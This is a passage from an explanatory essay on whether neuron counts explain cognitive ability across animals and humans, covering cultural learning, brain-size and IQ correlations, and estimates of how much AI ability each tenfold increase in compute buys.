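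The elephant is a difficult case for the theory that more neurons mean more ability. Before counting its neurons, Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues had proposed that cognitive ability depends on the combined number in the cortex and cerebellum. An elephant would rank well above a person by that measure. After the count, they concluded that ability depends on the number in the cortex, which puts people ahead.

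The elephant's cerebellum has 45 neurons for every one in the cortex, about ten times the usual ratio in mammals. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues suggest that the extra neurons may help control the trunk or process very low-pitched calls, which is a good reason to treat the cerebellum separately. But they narrowed the theory after seeing the count, so the elephant can't also independently confirm it. Based on their cortical neurons, elephants should perform between macaques and chimpanzees. A stronger test would be whether they do so on a wide range of tasks that don't depend on hands or eyesight.

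Honeybees pose the opposite problem, because they navigate well with about a ninetieth as many neurons as a mouse. They judge quantities less well. Bryer and colleagues cite an experiment in which bees trained with rewards chose correctly between four and eight items 54% of the time, little better than guessing. When the experimenters also punished mistakes, the figure rose to 64%.

Using these scores in the formula above, the bees' Weber fraction would be about 4.5 in the first case and 1.2 in the second. A bee has the same number of neurons however experimenters train it. Bryer and colleagues caution that insects may judge quantities by a different mechanism from mammals and birds, so the Weber fraction may not describe them well. Still, the difference shows that a test can easily measure motivation or training instead of ability.

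A vertebrate can also have very few neurons. Marhounová and colleagues report that the adult brain of *Danionella translucida*, a very small fish from Myanmar, has about 650,000 neurons, fewer than a honeybee's.

### Guppies and laboratory mice

Comparisons between species can't show that extra neurons cause better performance, because species also differ in their senses, diet and way of life. Breeding experiments provide better evidence. Researchers in Sweden bred guppies for large or small brains relative to their bodies, with three separate lines of each kind. After five generations, Marhounová and colleagues counted the neurons of 53 females. The large-brained fish had brains that were about 15% heavier than those of the small-brained fish and contained 12% more neurons, at a similar density.

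Earlier experiments had found that fish from the large-brained lines were better at learning mazes, learning about numbers, choosing mates and avoiding predators. They also adapted better when the experimenter reversed which choice brought a reward. Their eyesight was no sharper, so better vision doesn't explain the results.

This is the best evidence that more neurons can improve cognition within a species, but it isn't conclusive. Selection for brain size may have changed the fish in other ways, and comparing lines doesn't show that the individual fish with the most neurons learned best. Twelve per cent is also a small difference, about a twentieth of an order of magnitude. Covering the mouse–human gap in neurons would take 63 successive increases of that size, and the experiment can't show whether later increases would help as much as the first.

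In laboratory mice, by contrast, Neves and colleagues found that the number of neurons in several brain regions didn't predict how well the animals did on a set of behavioural tasks. Mice probably vary enough for an effect to show, since the highest total in the 2015 count of 19 mice was a third above the average. But a single animal's test scores are noisy, whereas the guppy experiments compared group averages. Jardim-Messeder and colleagues also note that mice with more neurons in a brain region tend to have smaller neurons there, which might cancel out some of the advantage.

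The evidence from raccoons is inconclusive. Bryer and colleagues cite a study in which the raccoons that did best on a puzzle box had more cells in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, but the extra cells may have been glia instead of neurons.

### Why these results give no exchange rate

We would need to know how much ability an animal gains from ten times as many neurons to convert the mouse–human gap in neurons into a gap in ability. On the cylinder task, the gain depends on which species are compared. Chimpanzees have about four times as many neurons as macaques and score 20 points higher. Chimpanzees also have about ten times as many neurons as ravens, by the estimate above, but score the same. Gorillas have brains seven times as large as capuchins' but score slightly lower.

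Species with larger brains and more neurons tend to rank higher across a range of tasks among primates, and on the cylinder task among birds. The size of the gaps between their scores depends on which tasks are used.

Even the rankings rest on less evidence than the number of species suggests, because related species aren't independent examples. Chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans all have large brains and did well on the cylinder task. If they inherited both traits from a common ancestor, they count as closer to one piece of evidence than four. Statistical methods can correct for this using the species' family tree, but they need data from many of its branches.

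In *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, Caspar, Gutiérrez-Ibáñez and colleagues (2025) write that they know of only one study on animal cognition that used both measured neuron counts and statistics that correct for ancestry. It looked at how often wild birds invent new ways of feeding, and found that both absolute and relative brain measures could predict this. Caspar and colleagues call neuron counts a "noisy" predictor and doubt that the result can be extended to other animals or abilities without further tests.

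### Could neuron counts reveal how dinosaurs thought?

In 2023 Herculano-Houzel estimated how many neurons *Tyrannosaurus rex* and other dinosaurs had in the telencephalon, the part of the forebrain that includes the pallium. She argued that large predatory dinosaurs had primate-like numbers of neurons and therefore shared important cognitive abilities with monkeys and apes. In 2024 Caspar and colleagues disputed both her estimates and the inference from neuron counts to cognitive abilities.

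Nobody can count the neurons of a dinosaur. Researchers start from an endocast, a cast of the space inside the skull, and make an estimate of the form

neurons = volume of the cavity × share filled by the telencephalon × neurons per unit of volume.

Only the first of these can be measured from a fossil. Living crocodiles' brains leave much of the cavity empty, and Caspar and colleagues think the same was true of many dinosaurs. Density is even harder to guess. Jardim-Messeder and colleagues examined eight carnivores and found cortical densities ranging from 1,130 neurons per milligram in the brown bear to 18,510 in the raccoon. Since density varies sixteenfold within a single order of mammals, choosing a dinosaur's density from its distant living relatives could make the total wrong by more than an order of magnitude.

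In 2025, Jensen and colleagues agreed that the dinosaur estimates were unreliable, but defended the number of neurons in the telencephalon as the best available brain measure for predicting cognition in living birds and mammals. They also argued that dinosaurs' brains were probably more like those of birds and mammals than those of crocodiles, because dinosaurs were endotherms, animals that produce their own body heat. On this theory, endotherms need so much food that they evolved larger brains with more densely packed neurons to help them find it.

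Caspar and colleagues reply that the fossils don't show the two changes happening together. Predatory dinosaurs were probably endotherms by the late Triassic, but some lineages still had small, simple brains about 150 million years later. They also object that none of the 16 papers Jensen and colleagues cited for a close link between cognition and neurons in the telencephalon examined neuron counts.

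Researchers also disagree about how well body size predicts the number of neurons. Caspar and colleagues calculate that body mass accounts for 78% to 82% of the variation in the number of telencephalic neurons among mammals, about 90% among primates and 60% among birds. If so, a *T. rex* might have had many neurons simply because it was enormous. Jensen and colleagues think body size is a much poorer guide, since a songbird has far more of these neurons than a reptile of the same weight.

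The percentages are high, but they describe variation across animals of very different sizes and leave room for large exceptions. The brown bear weighed nearly 80 times as much as the cat but had the same number of cortical neurons. Humans have about three times as many neurons as chimpanzees but are nowhere near three times as heavy. Body mass may explain why a large dinosaur would have more neurons than a small one, but we can't use it to determine how many neurons a dinosaur had or how it used them.

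Caspar's group and Jensen's both conclude that current estimates of dinosaur neuron counts are too vague to show how the animals thought. Caspar's group also withdrew an earlier argument that used whales as an example of animals with more cortical neurons than people but no greater cognitive ability. The lower count for the minke whale has made that example doubtful.

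## How much of the human lead over mice comes from language and culture?

Mice can learn a maze about as well as people do, at least when the maze is suited to mice. Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues, in *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* (2021), gave ten thirsty mice free access, one at a time, to a dark maze of tunnels with 63 junctions and 64 dead ends. Only one dead end had water. To get there directly from the entrance, a mouse had to choose correctly at six junctions in a row, with three options at each. The mice learned the way after about ten rewards, without any training.

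To compare this with other tasks, the researchers counted bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Six choices among three options contain

6 × log₂ 3 ≈ 9.5 bits.

The mice therefore learned about 10 bits in an hour. In a common laboratory task, a mouse turns a small steering wheel one way or the other depending on where a light appears, so it has only one bit to learn. Mice need about 10,000 trials over three to six weeks, and they still make many mistakes. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that mice learned the maze about 6,000 times faster than the wheel task. That difference of 3.8 orders of magnitude, between two tasks for the same kind of brain, is larger than the 3.1 orders of magnitude between mice and humans in number of neurons.

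### People in a mouse's maze

In *Humans and Mice Navigate Mazes Alike. Can AI Beat Them?*, Guimarães, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a virtual version of the maze and recruited 17 people online to play it. The players moved through the corridors as in a first-person video game, with their view limited to a step or two ahead to imitate a mouse in the dark. They earned money for finding the reward, but nobody told them where it was or how to earn it.

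In one hour, the people collected an average of 16.4 rewards inside the maze (± 10.0), while the mice in the earlier experiment collected 18.6 (± 5.4). Five of the 17 people and three of the ten mice improved suddenly, as if they had grasped the maze's layout. Both species found their way home faster than they had found the reward, even on the first trip. People took 6.4 minutes to reach the reward and 1.8 to return, while mice took 8.1 and 4.5. In an earlier comparison, Caltech graduate students performed about as well as mice in a simulated maze, according to the university's *Mice can learn much faster than previously thought* (2021).

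The samples are too small to show that the two species are equal. If the ± figures are standard deviations, the true average could be anywhere from four rewards higher for people to eight higher for mice. The conditions also differed, since the mice walked through real tunnels, which are a natural habitat for them, while the people pressed keys. Some players even did worse because they already knew a common trick for solving mazes, following the walls, which slowed them down.

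The maze also requires little cortex. Zheng (2026), in *Cognition with and without cortex*, tested mutant mice born without a hippocampus and without most of the neocortex. The mutants took about three times as long as normal mice to discover the reward, but then learned a short route to it after finding it once. They remembered mazes for weeks or months and got better at solving new ones. If mice can do this with so little cortex, a maze is a poor test of what people gain from 16 billion cortical neurons.

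The experiment also left out language. A person who knows the route can describe it in six words, and the next player can walk straight to the reward, while a mouse has to find the route for itself. An experimenter can also explain a task to a person, which may be one reason people learn two-choice laboratory tasks in seconds while mice take days.

### What could a person do alone?

To find out what a normal human brain can do without culture, someone would have to raise a child who learned nothing from other people, which would be unethical. The few children who have grown up in extreme isolation also suffered severe neglect, so their difficulties don't show what isolation from culture does by itself. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, expect that a child raised outside any culture would develop few of the cognitive skills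 that distinguish people from other animals. Such a child would have no language, no numerals and no techniques that others had worked out.

Better evidence comes from adults who lacked the local knowledge they needed. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich discusses several groups of lost explorers in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of supplies in the Australian interior, in a region where the Yandruwandha people lived well. The explorers learned to make flour from nardoo, a local fern, but apparently skipped preparation steps that remove most of a substance that destroys vitamin B1. They ate large amounts of the flour, grew weaker and died. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. The explorers had the same kind of brain as the Yandruwandha but lacked the knowledge built up there over many generations.

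Henrich and the psychologist Michael Tomasello, a co-author of the 2007 study, argue that this inherited knowledge accounts for most of what people can do and other animals can't. Children copy techniques closely, adults teach, and language lets people pass on facts about things that aren't present. Each generation can then add to what the previous one knew. Tomasello also stresses that people are unusually able and willing to share goals and attention with others, which makes teaching and working together much easier.

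A simple model shows why accurate copying matters so much. Suppose a group invents *a* useful techniques in each generation, and loses a share *d* of its existing ones because learners copy them badly. The number of techniques stops growing when inventions only just replace losses, which happens at

number of techniques = *a* ÷ *d*.

If each generation of a group invents one technique and fails to copy 10% of the existing ones, the group's stock levels off at 10 techniques. If it fails to copy only 1%, the stock levels off at 100. Better copying gives the group ten times as many techniques, although its members are no more inventive.

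### Toddlers and apes take the same tests

If people only had more general ability than apes, they should beat them by a similar margin on every kind of task. If they instead had a special talent for learning from others, young children should do better than apes mainly on social tasks. Herrmann and colleagues tested these predictions with 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. They chose this age because the children could talk but hadn't yet learned to read or calculate.

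Each participant did 16 tasks, which took three to five hours in total. The physical tasks included following a hidden reward as the experimenter moved it, choosing the larger of two quantities and using a stick to reach food. In the social tasks, participants had to copy a solution, use an experimenter's hints to find a reward, or work out what someone was trying to do. The table shows the average share of correct responses:

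| Type of task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causes and tools | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| **All physical tasks** | **68%** | **68%** | **59%** |
| Learning by watching | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Understanding others' aims and gaze | 65% | 40% | 36% |
| **All social tasks** | **74%** | **36%** | **33%** |

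Tomasello and Moll (2010) conclude that the difference between humans and apes can't be "a simple function of more cerebral horsepower". They add that the scores showed no sign of a general factor, meaning that individuals who did well on one kind of task didn't tend to do well on the others. The children had no overall lead on physical tasks, even though a toddler's brain is already more than twice as large as a chimpanzee's.

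But children did better than chimpanzees on three of the four tasks involving causes and tools, such as working out from a rattling noise which cup held a reward. The overall scores were equal only because 74% of the chimpanzees successfully used the stick, compared with 23% of the children. Each participant had one attempt at that task. Without it, the children's average for causes and tools rises to 80% and the chimpanzees' falls to 63%.

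The social result also depends heavily on one task, learning by watching, which had only three trials but counts for a third of the social score. Without it, the children's lead shrinks from 38 percentage points to 20, which is still a clear lead. The demonstrators were always human, which may have made the social tasks harder for apes. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies with these tasks found no sign that it mattered whether the other party was human or ape.

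Herrmann and colleagues suggest another explanation, that people are unusually good at understanding hidden causes. Someone's intention is a hidden cause of what they do, just as a reward inside a cup is a hidden cause of a rattle. This ability would explain why children did well on social tasks and on most of the causal ones, but it is broader than a talent for culture.

The tests may also be unable to detect differences in general ability. In *The lemur baseline*, Fichtel, Dinter and Kappeler (2020) gave them to three species of lemur, including the grey mouse lemur, whose brain is only 1.6 cubic centimetres. The scaling rule for primates suggests that a brain of this size has about 190 million neurons, which is less than three times as many as a mouse has and about 1/150 as many as a chimpanzee has. Chimpanzees did better than mouse lemurs on tasks about space and causes, but the two did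 not differ significantly on quantities or on the social tasks overall.

Fichtel and colleagues don't conclude that lemurs are as clever as apes. Their samples were small, and many of the tasks offered only two or three choices, so an animal could get the reward a third or half of the time by guessing. If two species whose brains differ more than 200-fold in volume score almost the same on such tests, a tie between toddlers and chimpanzees is weak evidence that their general abilities are equal. The children's large lead in learning from others is harder to dismiss.

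### Copying steps that seem pointless

Learners often can't tell which parts of a technique matter, as the example of Burke and Wills and nardoo shows. A learner who copies everything will waste some effort but won't leave out an essential step by mistake. Young children seem to copy this way.

Horner and Whiten (2005), in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, showed 12 young chimpanzees at a Ugandan sanctuary and children aged three and four how to get a reward out of a puzzle box. The demonstrator first removed a bolt on top and pushed a stick into the hole beneath it, which achieved nothing because a barrier inside blocked the stick. They then opened a door at the front and used the stick to pull out the reward.

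When the box was opaque, the chimpanzees copied both the useful and the useless steps. When it was transparent and they could see the barrier, they skipped the useless steps and went for the reward. The children copied the useless steps in both cases. Researchers call this overimitation, which means copying actions despite being able to see that they are unnecessary.

Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, found that children often kept copying an adult's unnecessary actions even under time pressure and after direct warnings. They argue that a child who watches an adult do something on purpose comes to believe that the action is necessary. Other researchers think children copy to fit in, or because they take the demonstration as a rule for how to use the object.

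Children might also copy just because they are in an experiment and want to please the adult. To rule this out, Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016, *Social Learning in the Real-World*) put a transparent puzzle box among the games at Edinburgh Zoo. A researcher posing as a visitor opened the box near a real visitor, adding some useless steps. Of 100 visitors who saw this and then opened the box, 84 copied at least some of the useless steps. Only 18 of the 121 who opened it without a demonstration did anything similar. Adults copied as much as children.

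Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues reviewed 54 studies in *'Over-imitation'* and concluded that people overimitate more in some situations than others, and that the habit is normally useful. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*, a review that disputes several parts of Tomasello's theory, accepts that there is no evidence of overimitation in apes.

Whether overimitation explains human culture is less certain. *Faithful replication of foraging techniques along cultural transmission chains* (Horner, Whiten and colleagues, 2006) showed that chimpanzees can also pass a way of getting food from one animal to the next. They copy well enough to keep a simple tradition going, but show little sign of building on it over generations. *Evidence for a sex effect during overimitation* points out that limits on how well other animals can represent a problem in their minds could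 also explain this lack of build-up. Many dogs copy a useless action the first time they see it, according to *Would dogs copy irrelevant actions from their human caregiver?*, though researchers disagree about whether this is overimitation. If it is, overimitation isn't enough to produce a culture like ours.

### Did larger brains make culture possible?

The opposing view is that people have a rich culture because they first had brains large enough to acquire one. Raising an animal among people doesn't give it human abilities. In the late 1940s Keith and Catherine Hayes brought up a chimpanzee called Viki in their home, and after years of training she could say about four words. Apes have poor control of their voices, but even those that learned a hundred or more hand signs never came close to the language of a three-year-old child.

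Fossils give this view some support. *Homo erectus* had a brain roughly twice the size of a chimpanzee's, but Herrmann and colleagues think that one to two million years ago it had probably not yet evolved the special human skills for culture. If so, much of the growth in brain size came before those skills. But early humans were already making stone tools, and someone who could learn to make them well would have had an advantage. Simple culture may therefore have favoured larger brains, which then made richer culture possible.

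*Scaling the human niche* (Hamilton, 2025) follows Herculano-Houzel in attributing human cognitive ability to the absolute number of neurons. Hamilton assumes that ability is proportional to the number of cortical neurons, so the argument can't be evidence for that relationship. Hamilton also gives culture a large role, because people in a network can share and combine ideas that no one could have produced alone.

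Carl Shulman, who writes about the future of AI, combines the two accounts. He argues that natural selection made human brains larger than mouse brains by many times the normal variation within either species, and that culture then multiplied what those brains could do. Over thousands of generations, people have put an enormous amount of thought into improving their language, tools and teaching methods. Mice can't use any of this beyond the little that people can teach them by training.

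Shulman argues that progress also depended on how many people could exchange ideas. Technology generally advanced faster in large, connected regions because more people there were inventing things. He thinks a somewhat less able human species might still have reached modern technology, but perhaps many times more slowly and with more trial and error.

Growth in energy use shows how much culture can add without a larger brain. Hamilton estimates that about 10 million people lived on Earth before farming and that together they used about a billion watts, mostly the energy in their food. In the 12,000 years since, humanity's total energy use has grown 17,000-fold, or by 4.2 orders of magnitude, while human brains have not gotten any larger. The population grew 800-fold, so energy use per person grew about 21-fold.

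### What follows for the mouse–human comparison

We can't split the human lead into percentages from brains and culture, just as we can't split a rectangle's area into percentages from width and height, because each depends on the other. A mouse gets almost nothing from human culture because it lacks a human brain, and even a human brain achieves far less without culture than it could with it.

Still, if accumulated knowledge accounts for much of what people achieve, the difference in achievement between humans and mice overstates the difference between one human brain and one mouse brain. Vaccines and spacecraft are the work of millions of people over many generations. Even among humans, differences in achievement are a poor guide to differences in brains. Hamilton puts energy use per person at 200 watts in South Sudan and 26,000 watts in Qatar, a 130-fold difference between people with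 the same kind of brain.

Culture can't explain the whole lead, though. Most of the gap in neuron count between mice and humans lies between mice and chimpanzees. Chimpanzees have very little accumulated culture, so any advantages they have over mice must come mainly from their brains, bodies and longer lives. The experiments on imitation and social learning compare people with apes, so they concern only the last half order of magnitude in neuron count.

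That last step may have had effects much larger than its size would suggest. Only humans have built up knowledge on a large scale. In the simple model of copying, reducing losses from 10% to 1% per generation leads to ten times as many techniques. If a larger brain, or a small change in how it worked, improved copying by that much, each person would have benefited modestly at first, but the benefit would have grown over many generations. This would not settle whether the change was a threshold that permanently separates humans from other animals. But if a modest change in brains did make culture possible, most of its effect came from what people later learned from one another, which measuring a single brain would not have revealed.

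## How much ability does a tenfold increase in size buy?

We have no unit of ability for comparing a mouse with a person, but psychologists can measure how much people differ. IQ tests put these differences on a scale where one standard deviation is 15 points, and brain scans show how much brain size varies. If people with larger brains also tend to have higher IQs, we can try to convert a ratio between two brain sizes into IQ points. We first express the ratio in standard deviations of brain size, then convert those into standard deviations of IQ.

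### The mouse–human gap in standard deviations of brain size

Carl Shulman worked out the first step using 75 million neurons for a mouse and 85 billion for a human, a ratio of 1,133. He took the standard deviation of human brain size to be about 10%. If each standard deviation multiplies brain size by 1.1, the number between a mouse and a human is

ln(1,133) ÷ ln(1.1) ≈ 74.

For chimpanzees, whose brains are about a third the size of ours, it is

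ln(3) ÷ ln(1.1) ≈ 12.

The answer depends on the assumption that each standard deviation multiplies brain size by 1.1. If a standard deviation instead adds a fixed amount, a tenth of the average human brain, then even a brain of size zero is only 10 standard deviations below average. The mouse is just under 10 below and the chimpanzee 6.7. We can hardly tell from measurements of people which version is right, because the two are almost identical within the human range. Two standard deviations above average is 1.21 times the average brain if we multiply and 1.20 times if we add.

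Shulman's figure shows that natural selection can produce far larger differences between species than exist within one, but not how those differences affect intelligence. As he points out, body mass follows the same pattern even more strongly, and nobody would use the difference in weight between a person and a mouse to measure the difference in their intelligence.

### Do people with larger brains have higher IQs?

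On average they do, but the link is weak. Researchers describe it with a correlation, r, which is 0 if there is no linear relation and 1 if one quantity predicts the other perfectly. The correlation is also the average number of standard deviations of IQ that go with one extra standard deviation of brain size. With an r of 0.24, people whose brains are one standard deviation larger score higher by an average of

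0.24 × 15 = 3.6 points.

Individuals vary widely around that average. Brain size accounts for r², or about 6%, of the variation in IQ.

The first study to use brain scans, in 1991, found a correlation of 0.51 between brain volume and intelligence in 40 college students, but larger samples have given lower figures. *Meta-analysis of associations between human brain volume and intelligence differences* (2015) combined 88 studies of more than 8,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24. It also found that researchers had often left weak results out of their reports, which made the link look stronger than it was.

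In *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (2022), Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues expanded the sample to more than 26,000 people and repeated the analysis in many defensible ways, varying which studies they included and how they combined them. The results ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, with most near 0.24. All were below the figure of about 0.40 argued for in *Brain Volume and Intelligence*, an earlier analysis that gave more weight to studies with thorough IQ tests.

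Single large studies avoid the problem of unpublished results. Nave, Jung and colleagues (2019), in *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?*, analysed 13,608 British adults according to a plan they had registered in advance. After adjusting for sex, age, height and ancestry, they found a correlation of 0.19 between brain size and test score. An extra 100 cubic centimetres of brain was associated with a score 0.14 standard deviations higher, or about 2 IQ points. The test was unreliable because it had only 13 questions and took two minutes, and correcting for this raises the correlation to as much as 0.25. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* used volunteers from the same health project, combined several tests into one score and found a correlation of 0.276.

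The true correlation is therefore probably between 0.2 and 0.3. All these studies measured brain volume. As Astral Codex Ten's *Why Should Intelligence Be Related To Neuron Count?* points out, nobody seems to have checked whether people with higher IQs have more neurons, perhaps because counting them involves dissolving the brain.

### Six standard deviations of IQ for a tenfold larger brain

Ryan Greenblatt worked out the second step in 2025, in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* Redwood Research is a nonprofit that works on AI safety, and Greenblatt wanted to know how much better AI would become with ten times the effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms). The human brain was one of several guides. Greenblatt took a standard deviation of brain size to be 12%, so a tenfold increase is

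ln(10) ÷ ln(1.12) ≈ 20 standard deviations of brain size.

With a correlation of 0.3, this gives

20 × 0.3 = 6 standard deviations of IQ,

or 90 points. The result changes in proportion to the correlation, and it is also sensitive to how much brain size varies:

| Correlation | Source | Standard deviations of IQ per tenfold increase, if brain size varies by 12% | If it varies by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
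| 0.19 | Nave and colleagues | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| 0.24 | Pietschnig and colleagues | 4.9 | 5.8 |
| 0.30 | Greenblatt | 6.1 | 7.2 |
| 0.40 | *Brain Volume and Intelligence* | 8.1 | 9.7 |

Greenblatt gives several reasons to lower the figure of 6 standard deviations before applying it to AI. One is that when developers use ten times as much training compute, they usually make the model about three times larger and train it on about three times as much data. If brain size corresponds to model size, ten times the compute is equivalent to only half an order of magnitude in brain size, a gain of 3 standard deviations.

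Larger brains may also have more synapses for their size, because each neuron has more neurons to connect to. If the number of synapses grows with the square of brain volume, a brain that is 12% larger has 25% more synapses, and ten times the computation again gives only 3 standard deviations. For an intermediate case with 19% more synapses, Greenblatt estimates 5 standard deviations, though the formula gives about 4. Chimpanzees seem to have fewer synapses per neuron in the neocortex than people do, which is some evidence for this adjustment.

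Part of the correlation may not be caused by size. Ageing shrinks the brain and also lowers test scores in other ways, and harmful mutations might do the same. One reason to raise the figure is that AI developers can increase a model's data along with its size, whereas a person with a larger brain doesn't get more experience to learn from. Greenblatt ends up with 2 to 6 standard deviations per tenfold increase in training compute, and gives this method less weight than the record of AI models.

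### Testing the method on the chimpanzee

We can check the conversion on an animal whose abilities we know. A chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's, which is 0.48 orders of magnitude. At 6 standard deviations of IQ per order of magnitude, chimpanzees should be

6 × 0.48 ≈ 2.9 standard deviations

below the human average. That is 43 IQ points, which puts them at about 57.

People with an IQ of 57 have an intellectual disability, but they can usually hold a conversation. Viki, a chimpanzee brought up in a human home, learned about four words. The predicted IQ of 57 is therefore much too high for a chimpanzee. Using the more careful estimate of the correlation from Nave and colleagues, 0.19, raises the prediction to 72.

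The method predicts what a person with a very small brain would be like if they grew up among people who talk. A chimpanzee differs from that person in many ways besides brain size. So the failure shows that we can't use the slope found among people to compare species, but it doesn't show that size is unimportant. *Meta-analysis of associations between human brain volume and intelligence differences* warns against the temptation to read the human correlation this way, and against treating brain size as a simple stand-in for intelligence even among people.

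The correlation may not measure the effect of size, because using the brain could change its size, or a good environment could improve both brain growth and test scores. But the evidence that size itself matters has become stronger. Lee, McGue and colleagues (2019), in *The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence*, compared siblings and found that the one with the larger brain tended to have the higher IQ, so differences between families can't explain the whole link.

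Genetic studies also suggest that larger brains raise IQ. If they do, a gene variant that enlarges the brain should usually raise IQ, but a variant that raises IQ need not enlarge the brain, since it could work in some other way. *Three Promising Directions in the Study of Intelligence With Genetic Methods* (Lee and Morris, 2025) describes results that fit this pattern. All 24 of the sites in the genome most clearly linked to brain volume affected IQ in the same direction as volume, but only 151 (62%) of the 243 sites most clearly linked to IQ affected both in the same direction.

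But the pattern weakened when larger studies added more sites. Lee and Morris suspect that volume is a proxy for something else, possibly the number of neurons in certain regions. If so, the slope for neurons could be much steeper than for volume, because brain volume is a poor guide to a person's neuron count. Among the five women whose neurons Lent's laboratory counted, the heaviest brain had fewer neurons than the lightest.

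The conversion also extrapolates far beyond the data. *Scaling laws vs individual differences* (2022), a blog post about this puzzle, notes that human brains vary less than twofold in size, or under 0.3 orders of magnitude. The mouse–human gap in neurons is ten times as wide on that scale. Even within the human range, Nave and colleagues found that the link between brain size and ability seemed to weaken or disappear among people with the largest and smallest brains. According to the University of Vienna's *Larger brains do not lead to high IQs*, people with megalencephaly, a condition that enlarges the brain, typically score below average on IQ tests.

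The difference between men and women is another exception. The figures from Nave and colleagues imply that the men's brains were about 180 cubic centimetres larger on average. At 2 IQ points per 100 cubic centimetres, men should score nearly 4 points higher, but the sexes differed very little on the tests. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* suggests that other features of the brain's structure and connections make up for the difference in size.

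Finally, IQ has no meaning this far from the average, because it only ranks people against one another. If scores follow a normal distribution, the highest and lowest of 8 billion people should be a little over 6 standard deviations from the average, at about 195 and 5. The method gives a mouse an IQ of about −175, which doesn't correspond to a position in any population. The predicted average IQ of 190 for a species with brains ten times the size of ours has the same problem. We would have to search through billions of people to find one with that score, if one exists, and we have no reason to think that the average member of that species would resemble that person.

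### Why should more neurons help at all?

A larger network can store more facts and more examples of solved problems, but extra storage doesn't explain much about performance on IQ tests, where people often have a minute or less to find the rule behind an unfamiliar pattern. Astral Codex Ten points out that a gifted beginner may do better on such puzzles than someone who has practised on thousands of them and has more of them in memory.

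A second explanation is that adding neurons reduces interference between concepts. A brain or an AI model may need to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so each neuron has to help represent several. In a small network, activity that represents one concept then partly activates others, and learning to solve one problem can make the network worse at another. With less interference, a larger network might be able to represent a difficult problem clearly for long enough to search for a solution.

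Larger networks can also represent more complicated relationships. To draw a curve using only straight lines, we can use many short lines instead of a few long ones. For a smooth curve, ten times as many lines reduce the largest error about a hundredfold. The gain is much smaller when the answer depends on many inputs, because the pieces have to cover every combination of them. If there are *d* inputs, the error typically falls as

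error ∝ (number of pieces)^(−2/*d*).

With 40 inputs, ten times as many pieces reduce the error by only 11%. This is a simplified picture of what a network does, but it shows how extra size can always help and still help very slowly.

Spare capacity may make learning faster too. If a network has barely enough neurons to represent the right answer, only one exact combination of connections will work. With more neurons, many combinations come close, so learning is likely to reach a fairly good one early and can then improve it step by step. We can't tell from any of these explanations how much ability a tenfold increase adds.

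### What a tenfold increase has bought in AI

AI models provide more direct evidence, because developers have repeatedly made them ten times larger. Greenblatt guesses that each tenfold increase in effective compute raises a model's ability by about 1.2 times the standard deviation among people in a profession, but adds that the uncertainty is huge. In this estimate, some of the increase also goes towards running three times as many copies, each 1.25 times as fast.

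The guess relies partly on exams that both people and AI models have taken. An exam's percentiles show what share of people a model beat, and we can convert these into standard deviations. A model that rises from the 50th percentile to the 84th has gained one. Greenblatt compared two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in this way:

| Exam | GPT-4's lead in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| AP Calculus (advanced school mathematics) | 1.9 |
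| GRE verbal (graduate school admission) | 1.4 |
| LSAT (law school admission) | 1.2 |
| GRE quantitative | 1.0 |
| SAT reading and mathematics (college admission) | 0.5 |

GPT-4's average lead over GPT-3.5 is 1.2 standard deviations. Greenblatt estimates that GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5, or 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude, so the gain per order of magnitude is between 0.8 and 1.2 standard deviations. The results vary nearly fourfold from exam to exam. Each exam also has a different group of test takers, and the same improvement amounts to more standard deviations in a group whose members are more alike.

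OpenAI's reasoning models give a similar result. Greenblatt found that o1 scored about one standard deviation above o1-preview, and o3 about one above o1, in both programming contests and a mathematics competition. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much compute as o1, and Greenblatt thinks the increase from o1-preview to o1 was about as large.

The board game Go suggests faster gains. Between the 15th and 40th hours of one training run, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero went from about the level of the thousandth-best human player to somewhat above the best. Greenblatt estimates this gain at about 1.9 standard deviations for less than three times the compute, or around 4 standard deviations per order of magnitude. But a single training run can make progress look too fast, and other versions of the program seem to have passed through the human range more slowly, so Greenblatt's final estimate is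 2 to 4 standard deviations per order of magnitude.

A rough estimate from 2026 is that each tenfold increase in effective compute raises ability by 50 IQ points, or 3.3 standard deviations, with a range of 25 to 100 points. The estimate comes from comparing people's results on IQ questions with models' results on AI benchmarks. On a typical IQ question, the share of people who answer correctly rises from 10% to 90% over about 50 IQ points. On a typical AI benchmark, models' scores rise from 10% to 90% as effective compute grows about tenfold. The weakness of this comparison is that it depends on how much test makers vary the difficulty of their questions. Scores rise faster on a benchmark whose questions are all about equally hard.

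Giving IQ tests to AI models produces a lower figure. In Maxim Lott's TrackingAI project, which uses questions that models are unlikely to have seen in training, scores rose from about 90 in early 2024 to about 125 by mid-2026, or roughly 15 to 20 points a year. Since effective compute has grown about tenfold a year, the gain is 1 to 1.3 standard deviations per order of magnitude, close to Greenblatt's guess. This figure may understate progress, because models find some questions much easier than people do and others much harder, which spreads their improvement over a longer period.

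Even if we knew the gain within the human range, we would need to know how to extend it. Greenblatt also considers measuring ability by rank, with each tenfold increase in effective compute improving a model's rank by a factor of 20. Suppose a profession has 2 million members and a model starts one standard deviation above the median:

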